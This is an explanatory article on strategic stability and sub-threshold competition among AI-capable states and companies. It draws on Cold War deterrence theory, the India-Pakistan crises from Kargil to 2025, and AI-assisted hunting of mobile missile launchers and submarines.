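# Strategic stability and competition below the threshold of war among AI-capable states and companies

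## What strategic stability means and how AI differs from nuclear weapons

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival sees an advantage in starting a major war or in striking first during a crisis. American strategists worked out the idea in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each acquiring the means to destroy the other. Analysts now also apply it to advanced artificial intelligence. Several states and companies have, or may soon have, AI systems they could use to do one another serious harm. This may deter all of them from major conflict, but it may also push their rivalry into forms short of war, such as sabotage, hacking, economic pressure and the copying of one another's models. Cold War writers debated a very similar question for decades, although AI lacks some of the features of nuclear weapons that they took for granted.

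### The terms

Writers use "strategic stability" in several senses. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a Washington think tank, set out three, the broadest of which covers any order in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations. It also complained that governments use the term without defining it. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text and defined none of them. Specialists mostly use a narrower definition. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* reports broad agreement among nuclear experts on two components: crisis stability, where nobody feels pressed to strike first when tensions rise, and arms race stability, where nobody is building up forces in search of superiority. War is still possible when both hold, but according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a war that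 breaks out in a stable situation is one that somebody deliberately chose.

Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which each rival can do the others harm they cannot prevent. Between nuclear powers it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If State A cannot destroy enough of State B's missiles and submarines in a surprise attack to prevent catastrophic retaliation, it gains nothing by going first. B can see this too, so it has no reason to launch early for fear of losing its weapons on the ground. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to develop the theory, suggested in the late 1950s that the main incentive for a surprise attack might be "the fear of being a poor second for not going first" (quoted in Kurita).

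Owning nuclear weapons does not by itself produce this result. Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence "is not automatic", since a force that cannot survive an attack invites one. Arms controllers therefore judged weapons by whether they threatened the other side's ability to retaliate. They considered inaccurate long-range missiles stabilising because these were useful only against cities, while missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads were destabilising, as were missile defences.

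Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm in response, while deterrence by denial discourages it by making it likely to fail. A government that fears intrusion into its power grid can threaten to retaliate or make the grid harder to break into. Punishment depends on attribution, which means identifying who carried out an act with enough confidence to respond, whereas better defenses work even against intruders who are never identified.

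Sub-threshold competition is coercion, sabotage, espionage or economic pressure that the attacker keeps below what the victim would treat as an act of war. The victim sets that threshold, often without announcing it, so the attacker has to guess where it is. A wrong guess can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what any side intended through error, misreading or loss of control.

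### The stability–instability paradox

If mutual vulnerability makes all-out war unthinkable, it may also make smaller fights safer to start. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that to the extent that the hydrogen bomb reduced the likelihood of full-scale war, it increased the possibility of limited war through local aggression. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* describes this as a widely held view at the time.

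In an often-cited 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished the nuclear balance (terror) from the conventional one (power). He argued that the more stable the nuclear balance became, the less stable the overall balance would be at lower levels of violence. If neither side can disarm the other, and both know it, "they will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war", and about limited use of nuclear weapons.

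Snyder had Europe in mind. Western strategists assumed that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had the stronger conventional forces. NATO made up the difference by threatening an American nuclear strike on the Soviet homeland, a policy that the Eisenhower administration announced in 1954 as Massive Retaliation. Once the Soviet Union could strike back with nuclear weapons, the threat became hard to believe, because carrying it out would have been suicide for the United States. The side with the bigger army might then feel free to use it. Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, summarized the paradox in 1984. In a sentence that Krepon quotes, he wrote that a military balance that is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war "will become less stable at lower levels of violence".

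The opposing argument rests on the observation that all-out war can happen without anyone choosing it. In his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis reported the paradox as an objection to the view that nuclear weapons keep the peace, then answered that a limited clash can grow through accident or loss of control. He wrote that the chance of this is impossible to quantify but significant, and that the destruction could be complete within days or hours, before anyone has time to negotiate. Schelling had called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". States that understand the risk will start a sharp confrontation only when they have a great deal to gain. Jervis gave an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error and President Kennedy remarked, "There is always some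 so-and-so who doesn't get the word."

The strategist Bernard Brodie took a similar but less reassuring view in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, published in the same year as Snyder's essay. He thought his colleagues were overestimating the chance of uncontrolled escalation, but expected that if general war did come, it would come through the escalation of lesser conflicts over isolated, regional issues. Others see nuclear weapons as much more pacifying than Jervis does. John Mearsheimer, quoted in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), holds that they make states "more cautious about using military force of any kind against each other".

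Much policy depended on who was right. If the slightest risk of escalation deterred a Soviet invasion, the West needed no special nuclear options and could pursue arms control. If it did not, the West had to make its threat to use nuclear weapons first credible again, either by acquiring the means to destroy Soviet forces before launch or by preparing for limited nuclear war. Kurita points out that the first option undermines the mutual vulnerability on which strategic stability rests. Fear of the paradox can therefore weaken stability even where the paradox never appears, and he counts that fear among the main drivers of the superpower arms race.

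The Cold War record does not settle the dispute. The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, which counts against Snyder's prediction in its strong form. But the Soviet leadership may never have wanted to invade, and Jervis himself thought the Soviet Union was basically a satisfied power. There was plenty of violence at lower levels. The superpowers fought through proxies and went through repeated crises, and Soviet and Chinese troops skirmished on their border when both countries had nuclear weapons. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, similarly interprets conflicts of 2025 as showing that nuclear deterrence imposes a "strategic ceiling" but leaves space beneath it for intense conventional fighting. The paradox seems to describe small and medium violence better than invasions of vital territory. The fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 is a closer test because both combatants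 had nuclear weapons.

### When a provocation pays

A simple sum shows what the two camps disagree about. Let a provocation, such as the seizure of a strip of disputed land, bring a gain worth 10, and let all-out war cost 1,000 in the same units. Call the chance that the provocation leads to all-out war *p*. The expected value of the provocation is

10 − (1,000 × *p*)

and this is positive only if *p* is below 10 divided by 1,000, which is 1%. At a 5% chance of escalation the expected cost is 50, the provocation loses 40 on balance, and a government that does the sum is deterred. At 0.5% the expected cost is only 5, and the provocation pays by 5.

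Snyder and his critics can both accept this calculation, including the 10 and the 1,000. They disagree about how mutual vulnerability affects *p*. Snyder's reasoning implies that it pushes *p* towards zero, because no sane victim would answer a local attack with a step that destroys its own cities. Jervis's implies that *p* stays well above zero, because escalation can happen without a sane decision. With a loss as large as 1,000, their disagreement comes down to a percentage point or two in *p*, which nobody can measure.

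The attacker also has some control over *p*. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models a challenger who faces a trade-off between power and risk, and who uses less military force when the defender is likely to be more resolute. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* makes the related assumption that conventional forces affect both the local balance and the danger of nuclear war. This gives an attacker a reason to act in small steps, as happens in much sub-threshold competition. An attacker could divide the seizure worth 10, which carries a 5% risk, into ten steps worth 1 each. If no single step gives the victim a cause for war, the risk per step might be 0.05%. Each step would then bring a gain of 1 for an expected loss of 0.5, so the attacker would benefit from taking the ten steps but not from seizing everything at once.

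Even if Snyder is right, Brodie's worry still applies to repeated provocations. A provocation with a 0.5% risk of all-out war passes the test every time, but if the risks are independent, a hundred such provocations carry about a 39% chance that at least one leads to all-out war.

Leaders act on what they believe *p* to be. Jervis cites a finding by Alexander George and Richard Smoke that states which challenge deterrence have almost always believed they could calculate and control the risks. A leader who estimates the risk at 0.5% when it is really 5% will go ahead with the provocation. Jervis also notes that starting a war one expects to lose can be rational if the alternative looks worse. If doing nothing would mean a loss of 100, and the provocation would prevent that loss, the break-even risk in the example rises from 1% to 11%. A government that expects a rival to pull decisively ahead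 of it is in roughly this position.

Some strategists want to raise *p* on purpose. An article in War on the Rocks describes "optimum instability," which means holding a rival's nuclear arsenal at some risk so that its leaders stop believing they can provoke others with impunity. The aim is enough instability to discourage aggression without inviting disaster, but no one can measure instability, so no one knows what that level is.

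### What changes with AI

The figure of 1,000 for the harm of the worst outcome is the hardest part of the calculation to apply to AI. Jervis attributed the nuclear powers' caution to the scale of the devastation, the speed at which it could arrive, and the certainty that neither side would escape it. AI has shown nothing comparable so far. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, contrasts the instant and visible effect of the atomic bomb with technologies such as electricity, which took years or decades to spread through economies. The same essay acknowledges that a superintelligent system, one that surpasses people in every intellectual field, might disable an enemy's defences outright. Until such a system exists, rivals can only guess how much harm the worst outcome would do. If they put it at 100 instead of 1,000, the break-even risk for the same provocation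 rises to 10%, and many more provocations become worthwhile.

AI and nuclear weapons also differ in who owns them. Only governments own nuclear arsenals, and few have one, while private companies build leading AI systems and some release models that anyone can download and run. The state isolated the scientists of the Manhattan Project, according to the Modern War Institute essay, whereas recent progress in AI owes much to openly published models. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats it as an open question how far AI will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological attacks. OpenAI has a stake in how governments answer that question, though outside analysts raise it too.

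Deterrence by punishment works when the culprit is known and has something to lose. A company has revenue and staff but no territory or army, and someone running a downloaded model may have nothing that a state can usefully threaten. More actors also mean many more relationships to manage, with 45 among ten rivals compared with one between two. Critics already faulted Cold War theory for considering only Washington and Moscow. Yet wide ownership could be stabilising. When copies of a capability sit in many places, no single attack can remove it, so there is less to gain from striking first, much as there was once states put missiles on submarines. The cases will have to show whom victims hold responsible when a company's system does the damage, and whether companies can deter one another at all.

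Outsiders can also see much less of AI development than of nuclear weapons development. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters within weeks, though some senior American officials refused to believe there had been a test until they saw further evidence. A new AI capability leaves no fallout, and the Modern War Institute essay cites Washington's surprise at the cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Inspecting a finished model would not fully solve the problem. Pruet and colleagues observe that models which reason before answering can do many tasks only with enough computing power. A developer may therefore not know the limits of its own system.

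A strength that rivals cannot see does not deter them. A government that can only imagine a rival's lead may act early, out of what Schelling described as the fear of being a poor second. Uncertainty could also restrain it, since a government that cannot gauge the balance cannot be confident that a first strike would work. The difficulty of seeing a rival's capabilities also affects any scheme that depends on noticing its progress, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Agreements to limit AI face the same difficulty because they need verification, which means checking a promise without relying on the rival's word. It is still unclear whether rivals know enough about each other to be deterred, and whether ignorance makes them careful or hasty.

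Finally, AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civil and military purposes, so possession alone does not reveal intent. Pruet and colleagues compare it to the marine chronometer, a device for commercial navigation that also transformed naval warfare. Nuclear technology has civil uses in reactors, but a warhead on a missile has only a military purpose, and arms controllers could sort missiles by what they were suited for. AI models are hard to sort this way because a system that finds flaws in its owner's software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's software for an attacker to use.

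AI's mix of civil and military uses blurs the threshold between acts that a victim treats as ordinary competition and acts that it treats as a reason to retaliate. A ban on selling advanced chips may look like arms control to the government that imposes it and like economic warfare to the one that loses the chips. An attack on a data centre may disrupt both military planning and hospital records, and the attacker may not know which of the two the victim will regard as the target. Civil uses also make restraint harder, because a state that gives up the dangerous uses of a general-purpose system may have to give up profitable ones too.

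## Limited fighting between India and Pakistan under nuclear deterrence

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February their prime ministers signed the Lahore Declaration, which promised policies to prevent nuclear and conventional conflict. By then Pakistani soldiers were already on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the de facto border in disputed Kashmir. The war that followed and the three crises since are the best-documented test of the stability–instability paradox.

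### Four crises

According to S. Paul Kapur's *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (2008), Pakistani soldiers disguised as local militants entered Indian-held territory in late 1998 and took mountain positions up to 12 kilometres inside it. India found out in May 1999, when a patrol sent to check a tip from two villagers disappeared. The local commander first estimated that there were 100 or more intruders, then 800, and by the end of the month the army knew there were more. Sumit Ganguly's *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008) describes them as well supplied, with artillery and snowmobiles. From the heights near Kargil, they could cut the road that supplied Indian troops further north, including those on the Siachen Glacier, which Pakistan also claims.

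India attacked uphill with infantry and artillery, and from 26 May with aircraft. Widening the war would have made the attack easier, but the government told its forces to stay on their own side of the Line of Control. Pilots obeyed even though this left them more exposed to ground fire. Pakistan maintained that the intruders were Kashmiri volunteers. On 31 May its foreign secretary said that the country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal", which most observers took as a veiled nuclear threat. By late June India had retaken several key positions. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July to seek a face-saving way out, and President Clinton told him to withdraw unconditionally. The fighting ended in mid-July, after more than 1,000 Indians and Pakistanis had died.

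The next crisis began on 13 December 2001, when gunmen attacked the Indian parliament while it was in session. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and sent 500,000 troops to the border and the Line of Control. Pakistan mobilised too, and soon about a million soldiers faced each other. India planned to strike training camps and seize ground in Pakistani Kashmir, but held off after President Pervez Musharraf banned both groups and promised in a televised speech to stop terrorism from Pakistani soil. On 14 May 2002 another attack killed more than 30 people at an Indian army camp, mostly soldiers' wives and children. India now planned to send three armoured strike corps into Pakistan itself. American officials pressed Musharraf into also promising to end infiltration permanently, and India began to withdraw in October without attacking.

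On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. India claimed to have killed a large number of militants, while Pakistan said the bombs had landed on a wooded hillside. The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs near Indian military positions in Kashmir, and Pakistan said they had missed on purpose. Pakistan also shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. During the same clash Indian air defenders shot down one of their own helicopters by mistake, killing six airmen. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and neither government escalated further.

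The fighting of May 2025 followed the killing of 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near the Kashmiri town of Pahalgam on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab province, and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft. Over the next three days the two sides sent waves of drones at each other, and by 10 May each was attacking the other's air bases. President Trump announced a ceasefire that day, though India has always insisted that the two armies arranged it directly. The two governments' counts of their own dead add up to fewer than a hundred people. India also claimed to have killed more than a hundred militants.

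Long-range missiles and drones meant that India no longer had to choose, as it did in 1999, whether to send pilots into Pakistani airspace. Aircraft can now hit targets deep inside the other country from their own airspace, and a lost drone does not give the enemy a prisoner to display. These weapons also shortened the 2025 crisis. In 2001–02 India took weeks to move its army into position, so it lost the element of surprise and American diplomats had time to shuttle between the capitals. In 2025 neither side needed to mobilise an army before striking, and within four days the targets had expanded from militant compounds to air bases. One of the bases India hit is in Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. Kapur had warned in 2008 that Pakistan might see rapid Indian gains as a threat to its existence, particularly if they endangered its control over its nuclear forces.

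India has gone further each time it has used force. It stayed behind the Line of Control in the 1999 Kargil war, bombed one site in Pakistan proper in 2019 and hit air bases in several provinces in 2025. It has not sent an army across the international border since 1971, which fits the "strategic ceiling" that Park sees in the conflicts of 2025. Below that ceiling, the targets have become more sensitive, but no later crisis has killed as many soldiers as Kargil.

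### What caused the risk-taking and the restraint

Kapur, then a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that nuclear weapons made South Asia more dangerous because they protected Pakistan from the consequences of provoking India. After its defeat in 1971, when it lost what is now Bangladesh, Pakistan stopped challenging India for Kashmir until the late 1980s, when it was acquiring a nuclear capability. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, told him that in 1989 and 1996 the army had brought her plans resembling the Kargil operation. She said the army was confident that India could not wage a conventional war against a nuclear Pakistan, but she rejected the plans because Pakistan lacked the diplomatic resources to turn a military success into a broader one. Jalil Jilani, a former foreign ministry official, told him that the 1998 nuclear tests had made Pakistan's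 leaders more willing to act, and that they also expected a clash between nuclear powers to bring foreign governments into the Kashmir dispute.

Ganguly, then at Indiana University, replies that Pakistan's growing boldness coincided with other changes. The end of the Soviet war in Afghanistan freed military resources for a new campaign, and an uprising with local causes broke out in Indian Kashmir. He doubts that anyone can firmly separate the effect of the bomb from the effects of these changes. However, he has largely conceded the point about Kargil. In a book that Kapur quotes, he and Devin Hagerty wrote that without nuclear weapons Pakistan probably would not have undertaken "the Kargil misadventure in the first place".

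Their sharper disagreement concerns Indian restraint. Ganguly compares 1999 with 1965, when Pakistan also sent infiltrators into Kashmir. In 1965 India attacked across the international border within a week of the outbreak of war and reached the outskirts of Lahore, despite having an untested prime minister, an army still recovering from defeat by China, and fewer modern aircraft than Pakistan. In 1999 it had a more confident government, a much stronger army, and at least two strike corps ready in Punjab, but it kept its forces on its own side. Ganguly finds the obvious alternative explanations weak. He argues that a nationalist government that had tested nuclear weapons despite international opposition, and that faced an election, was unlikely to hold back for the sake of foreign opinion, and that the war continued well after American pressure began. He therefore attributes India's restraint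 to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

Kapur asked Indian leaders why they had decided not to cross the Line of Control (LoC) during the 1999 Kargil war. V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army at the time, said that the government stayed behind the line mainly to win international support. He added that "if the tactical situation had not gone well, India would have crossed the LoC". The prime minister, defence minister and national security adviser of the time gave similar accounts. They did not think that crossing would have led to nuclear war, since Pakistan had just crossed without causing one. But Malik accepted that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had ruled out a full-scale war.

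Officials who claim years later that they were not afraid are not ideal witnesses. Kapur answers that they could just as easily have burnished India's reputation for restraint by denying that they ever considered crossing the Line of Control, and that they admitted to being deterred from full-scale war. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, compare the two explanations of Kargil and conclude that the available evidence cannot decide between them. The crises since Kargil favour Kapur on this point. India struck across the line in 2019 and 2025, when Pakistan still had nuclear weapons, much as Malik said it would have done in 1999 if necessary. But by then India had better weapons and better plans for limited war, so these strikes are not a clean test of what its leaders would have dared in 1999.

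Both men agree that nuclear weapons have deterred India from trying to defeat Pakistan outright, but they disagree about what would have happened without those weapons. In *Toward Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2009), Ganguly contends that both crises would have ended in full-scale war. That is plausible for a crisis already under way, but if Pakistan would not have gone into Kargil without the bomb, there might have been no war in 1999.

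Kapur also thinks most scholars misapply the paradox to South Asia. Snyder was writing about the side with the stronger army, whereas Pakistan has the weaker one. Kapur argued in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) that if nuclear escalation were very unlikely, India could use its larger army freely and Pakistan would have good reason to avoid provoking it. Pakistan's protection comes from the danger that a full-scale Indian response would end in nuclear war.

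This argument therefore involves two risks, whereas the previous section's calculation had one. Pakistan would dare to make a small incursion only if the chance of it leading directly to nuclear war were low, and India would hold back from an all-out reply only if the chance of that reply leading to nuclear war were high. A weaker state that wants to change the status quo benefits from the gap between the two risks. On this view, making nuclear war less likely would discourage Pakistani aggression, whereas on Snyder's view it would encourage Soviet aggression.

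### Counting wars between nuclear pairs

Other political scientists have looked for the paradox in statistics on the whole international system. Robert Rauchhaus, in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, and separated wars from lesser disputes. He found that when both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply but risk-taking in lesser disputes increased. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. The results seemed to confirm the paradox in full.

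According to Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. No historical record could support such a number. If a comparable pair without nuclear weapons fought once a century, a rate 2.7 million times lower would mean one war in 270 million years of observation. By Bailo and Goldsmith's count, there were only 1,115 years of observation for all the world's nuclear pairs combined between 1954 and 2010.

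In a post for the London School of Economics, Bell and Miller (2013) explained that they had reproduced Rauchhaus's published results from his data and code, then traced the size of the estimated effect of nuclear weapons on war to a computational error. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Great powers have other reasons to avoid fighting one another, such as the losses they would suffer in a conventional war, and most nuclear states are not neighbours.

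Bell and Miller reach a different answer on low-level conflict for another reason. They take account of each pair's record before it went nuclear. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought three wars before either had a bomb, so in a simple comparison some of the hostility that led them to build nuclear weapons looks like an effect of those weapons. After adjusting for this earlier record, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. When only one side had nuclear weapons, they found more low-level conflict but not more war. They attribute this to nuclear states widening their interests and starting disputes with countries they had not fought before.

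With so few cases, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there is no effect. The table shows the number of pairs of each kind in Bailo and Goldsmith's data and how much those pairs fought, on a scale from 0 (no militarised dispute that year) to 6. Bailo and Goldsmith count India and Pakistan as a nuclear pair from 1990, when Pakistan is thought to have acquired a usable capability.

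| Pairs, 1954–2010 | Years of observation | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States–China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States–Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 47 | 0.80 |
| All 44 nuclear pairs | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| 1,627 pairs with one nuclear state | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| 13,813 pairs with none | 513,622 | 0.01 |

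India and Pakistan account for under 2% of the years observed for nuclear pairs but, if the averages are multiplied out, about a quarter of the conflict measured among those pairs. More than half of the 44 pairs had no conflict. Some are allies, such as Britain and France, and provide no evidence about deterrence. The comparison group is also poor evidence because it consists largely of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which had little reason to fight and no prospect of a nuclear standoff. Bailo and Goldsmith make this criticism of both earlier studies.

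Their own method, synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison for one pair of states at a time. They weight other pairs with a similar history of conflict so that the mixture closely tracks India and Pakistan before 1990, then check whether the real pair diverges from it afterward. India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart. China and India, which became a nuclear pair in 1988 by the study's dating, did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although that pair could be observed for only a few years after 2006. The data stop in 2010, ten years before a border clash that killed at least 20 Indian and 4 Chinese soldiers.

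Drawing on Powell's model of brinkmanship, Bailo and Goldsmith suggest that the paradox should appear where one side is much weaker but cares more about the issue. Pakistan has less than a fifth of India's military capabilities on the index they use, and sees Kashmir as tied to its own existence. North Korea also fits the description but did not behave as predicted, so the suggestion holds in one of the two cases.

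Results also depend on how researchers define and count conflicts. Kargil, with over 1,000 battle deaths, meets the standard definition of a war, but Powell cites it as an example of low-level conflict. The usual data on clashes between states also omit much of the conflict carried out through armed groups. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. If that finding holds up, earlier researchers may have missed the paradox because they overlooked fighting by proxies.

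### How far the precedent reaches

The South Asian record gives some reason to expect that rivals with dangerous AI systems would avoid all-out conflict but still hurt one another. It also suggests that the weaker, more dissatisfied side might start the fighting. In Kashmir, Pakistan was that side, and it took risks because it expected India's fear of escalation to protect it. A state that is behind in AI could take similar risks if it believes its rival is afraid to retaliate fully. But the rival's patience would be a poor guide to its future conduct, since India spent the years after Kargil looking for ways to punish Pakistan below the nuclear threshold and eventually used them.

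AI-capable states might also work through hackers or companies, as Pakistan worked through militants. A government that does this can deny responsibility, as Pakistan did at Kargil, but it may also lose control of the groups it uses. Ganguly doubts that Pakistan could direct every group it had armed. When such a group attacks, the victim must decide whether to punish the government behind it for an act that government may not have ordered.

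Other parts of the precedent apply poorly to AI. India and Pakistan had both demonstrated their weapons in public, so neither needed to guess whether the other could destroy its cities. Indian leaders could also signal restraint by staying on their side of a mapped line, and Pakistan could see that they had. Rivals in AI have no such line, and an intruder in a computer network may be there to steal, to spy or to prepare an attack. The grievances also differ. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a paper on India's approach to nuclear crises, notes that the United States and China are far apart, have no direct territorial dispute, and do not face chronic terrorism from each other. Without a dispute like Kashmir, there may be less to fight over and fewer occasions for violence, though economic and technological rivalry can cause other disputes.

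American diplomacy is the hardest part of the India-Pakistan case to reproduce. Moeed Yusuf's *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, a study of American crisis management in South Asia, describes Kargil as the first crisis between two regional nuclear powers and notes that it took place when the world had a single superpower. The United States could pressure both governments in 1999 and 2002 because each wanted something from it. Pakistan had even counted on nuclear danger to draw outsiders in. In a confrontation between the United States and China over AI, Washington would be one of the parties, and no third state has comparable influence over both.

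## AI and the survival of nuclear retaliatory forces

Like India and Pakistan, the larger nuclear powers rely on second-strike capability, much of which depends on concealment. Missile silos cannot move, and enemies know where they are, so Russia and China also carry missiles on heavy trucks that can leave their garrisons and hide. The United States keeps part of its arsenal on submarines, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

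A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have argued since 2006 that such attacks are becoming easier. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), they wrote that accurate guidance had made hardened silos less safe and that better sensors were making hidden weapons less safe too. AI matters mainly for the hidden weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could examine far more of them.

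### Finding a missile truck

To destroy a launcher that has left its garrison, an attacker must get an image of it, recognise it, keep track of it and hit it before it moves away. AI helps most with recognition, but the attack fails if any step fails.

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land for about 30% of all hours. They checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

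Radar works at night and through cloud, but until recently it cost too much. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years. According to figures cited by Fetter and Sankaran, it could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20–40% of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes. Another mode, which detects vehicles only while they are moving, could have watched fairly fast ones 40–67% of the time under the most optimistic assumptions. Providing one-metre images 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing about $1 billion.

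The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each surveys the ground about a hundred times more slowly than the 2007 designs, but hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface continuously. Cost therefore no longer rules out the coverage needed to hunt for launchers.

Machine learning is well suited to recognizing missile launchers because software can learn from existing pictures, including those of launchers that China parades through Beijing. But trucks far outnumber launchers, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a program examines 200,000 trucks and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will report 200 false launchers, possibly more than the number of real ones. Combining different kinds of evidence, known as data fusion, can remove many of these errors. If a separate check of radio signals clears nine in ten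 of the false alarms, 20 remain.

The defender can make both checks harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried inside a vehicle that looked exactly like a common semi-truck. Nothing in a satellite image would have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks. Fetter and Sankaran add that generative AI could produce decoy radio traffic, and that hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap.

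Tracking is vulnerable to even simpler measures. Launcher crews can move in short bursts between tunnels and bridges, or under netting over roads. They can send out decoy vehicles, and in wartime their government could attack the satellites. The defender has no reason to rehearse all of these measures where the attacker can watch, so some of them might be new to the attacker's software when they are used in the war.

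### The barrage calculation

A launcher keeps moving between the last sighting and the explosion. Most unclassified studies assume that the attacker deals with this by bombarding the whole area the launcher could have reached. Let *v* be the launcher's speed, *t* the delay between the last sighting and the explosion, and *r* the distance within which one warhead destroys the launcher. The launcher could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, whose area is π(*vt*)². Each warhead clears an area of π*r*². Dividing the first area by the second gives the approximate number of warheads:

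N ≈ (*vt* / *r*)²

At 50 km/h, a launcher travels 16.7 km in 20 minutes. If *r* is 3 km, the attacker needs about (16.7 / 3)², or 31, warheads. With a delay of 5 minutes, the launcher travels only 4.2 km and the attacker needs about 2. Cutting the delay to one quarter cuts the number of warheads needed to one sixteenth. The table gives other cases with *r* at 3 km, rounded up to whole warheads.

| Delay | Open country, 50 km/h | Open country, 100 km/h | Single straight road, 50 km/h |
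|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 31 | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 31 | 124 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 70 | 278 | 9 |

With a 20-minute delay, an attacker would need about 3,100 warheads against a hundred launchers in open country, twice the New START treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia. With a 5-minute delay, the attacker would need about 200. Planners therefore worry about faster image analysis even if it saves only 15 minutes.

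But AI can shorten only part of the delay. A land-based missile takes up to about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and that flight time alone corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Missiles from a submarine close to the enemy's coast could arrive in under ten minutes. A five-minute delay would probably require aircraft or drones already overhead, or missiles that can receive new coordinates in flight. The defender can also quadruple the number of warheads the attacker needs by driving twice as fast.

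The formula leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions would help the attacker. Heavy trucks mostly stay on roads, and on a single road the number of warheads grows in proportion to the delay instead of its square. The truck may also have stopped. Other omissions help the defender:

- Circles cannot cover an area without overlapping. Full coverage in the five-minute case takes four warheads, not two.
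- Some warheads fail, and early explosions can destroy later arrivals.
- The attacker has to bombard false targets too. The 20 false alarms left over from the earlier example would use up another 620 warheads at a 20-minute delay.
- The launcher's crew may fire during the delay.

The formula also takes no account of the people living under the barrage.

### The "transparent ocean"

Some analysts warn of a "transparent ocean", in which cheap underwater drones and sensors, with AI to interpret their signals, would make submarines detectable wherever they went. The software would combine sonar with magnetic detectors, which pick up the disturbance caused by a steel hull, and with radar images of wakes on the surface. It would search data from thousands of sensors for patterns too faint for a human operator to notice. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is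 a partial precedent. It worked fairly well because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

Submarines in the open ocean are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other radio waves, so navies depend on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it on the way. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

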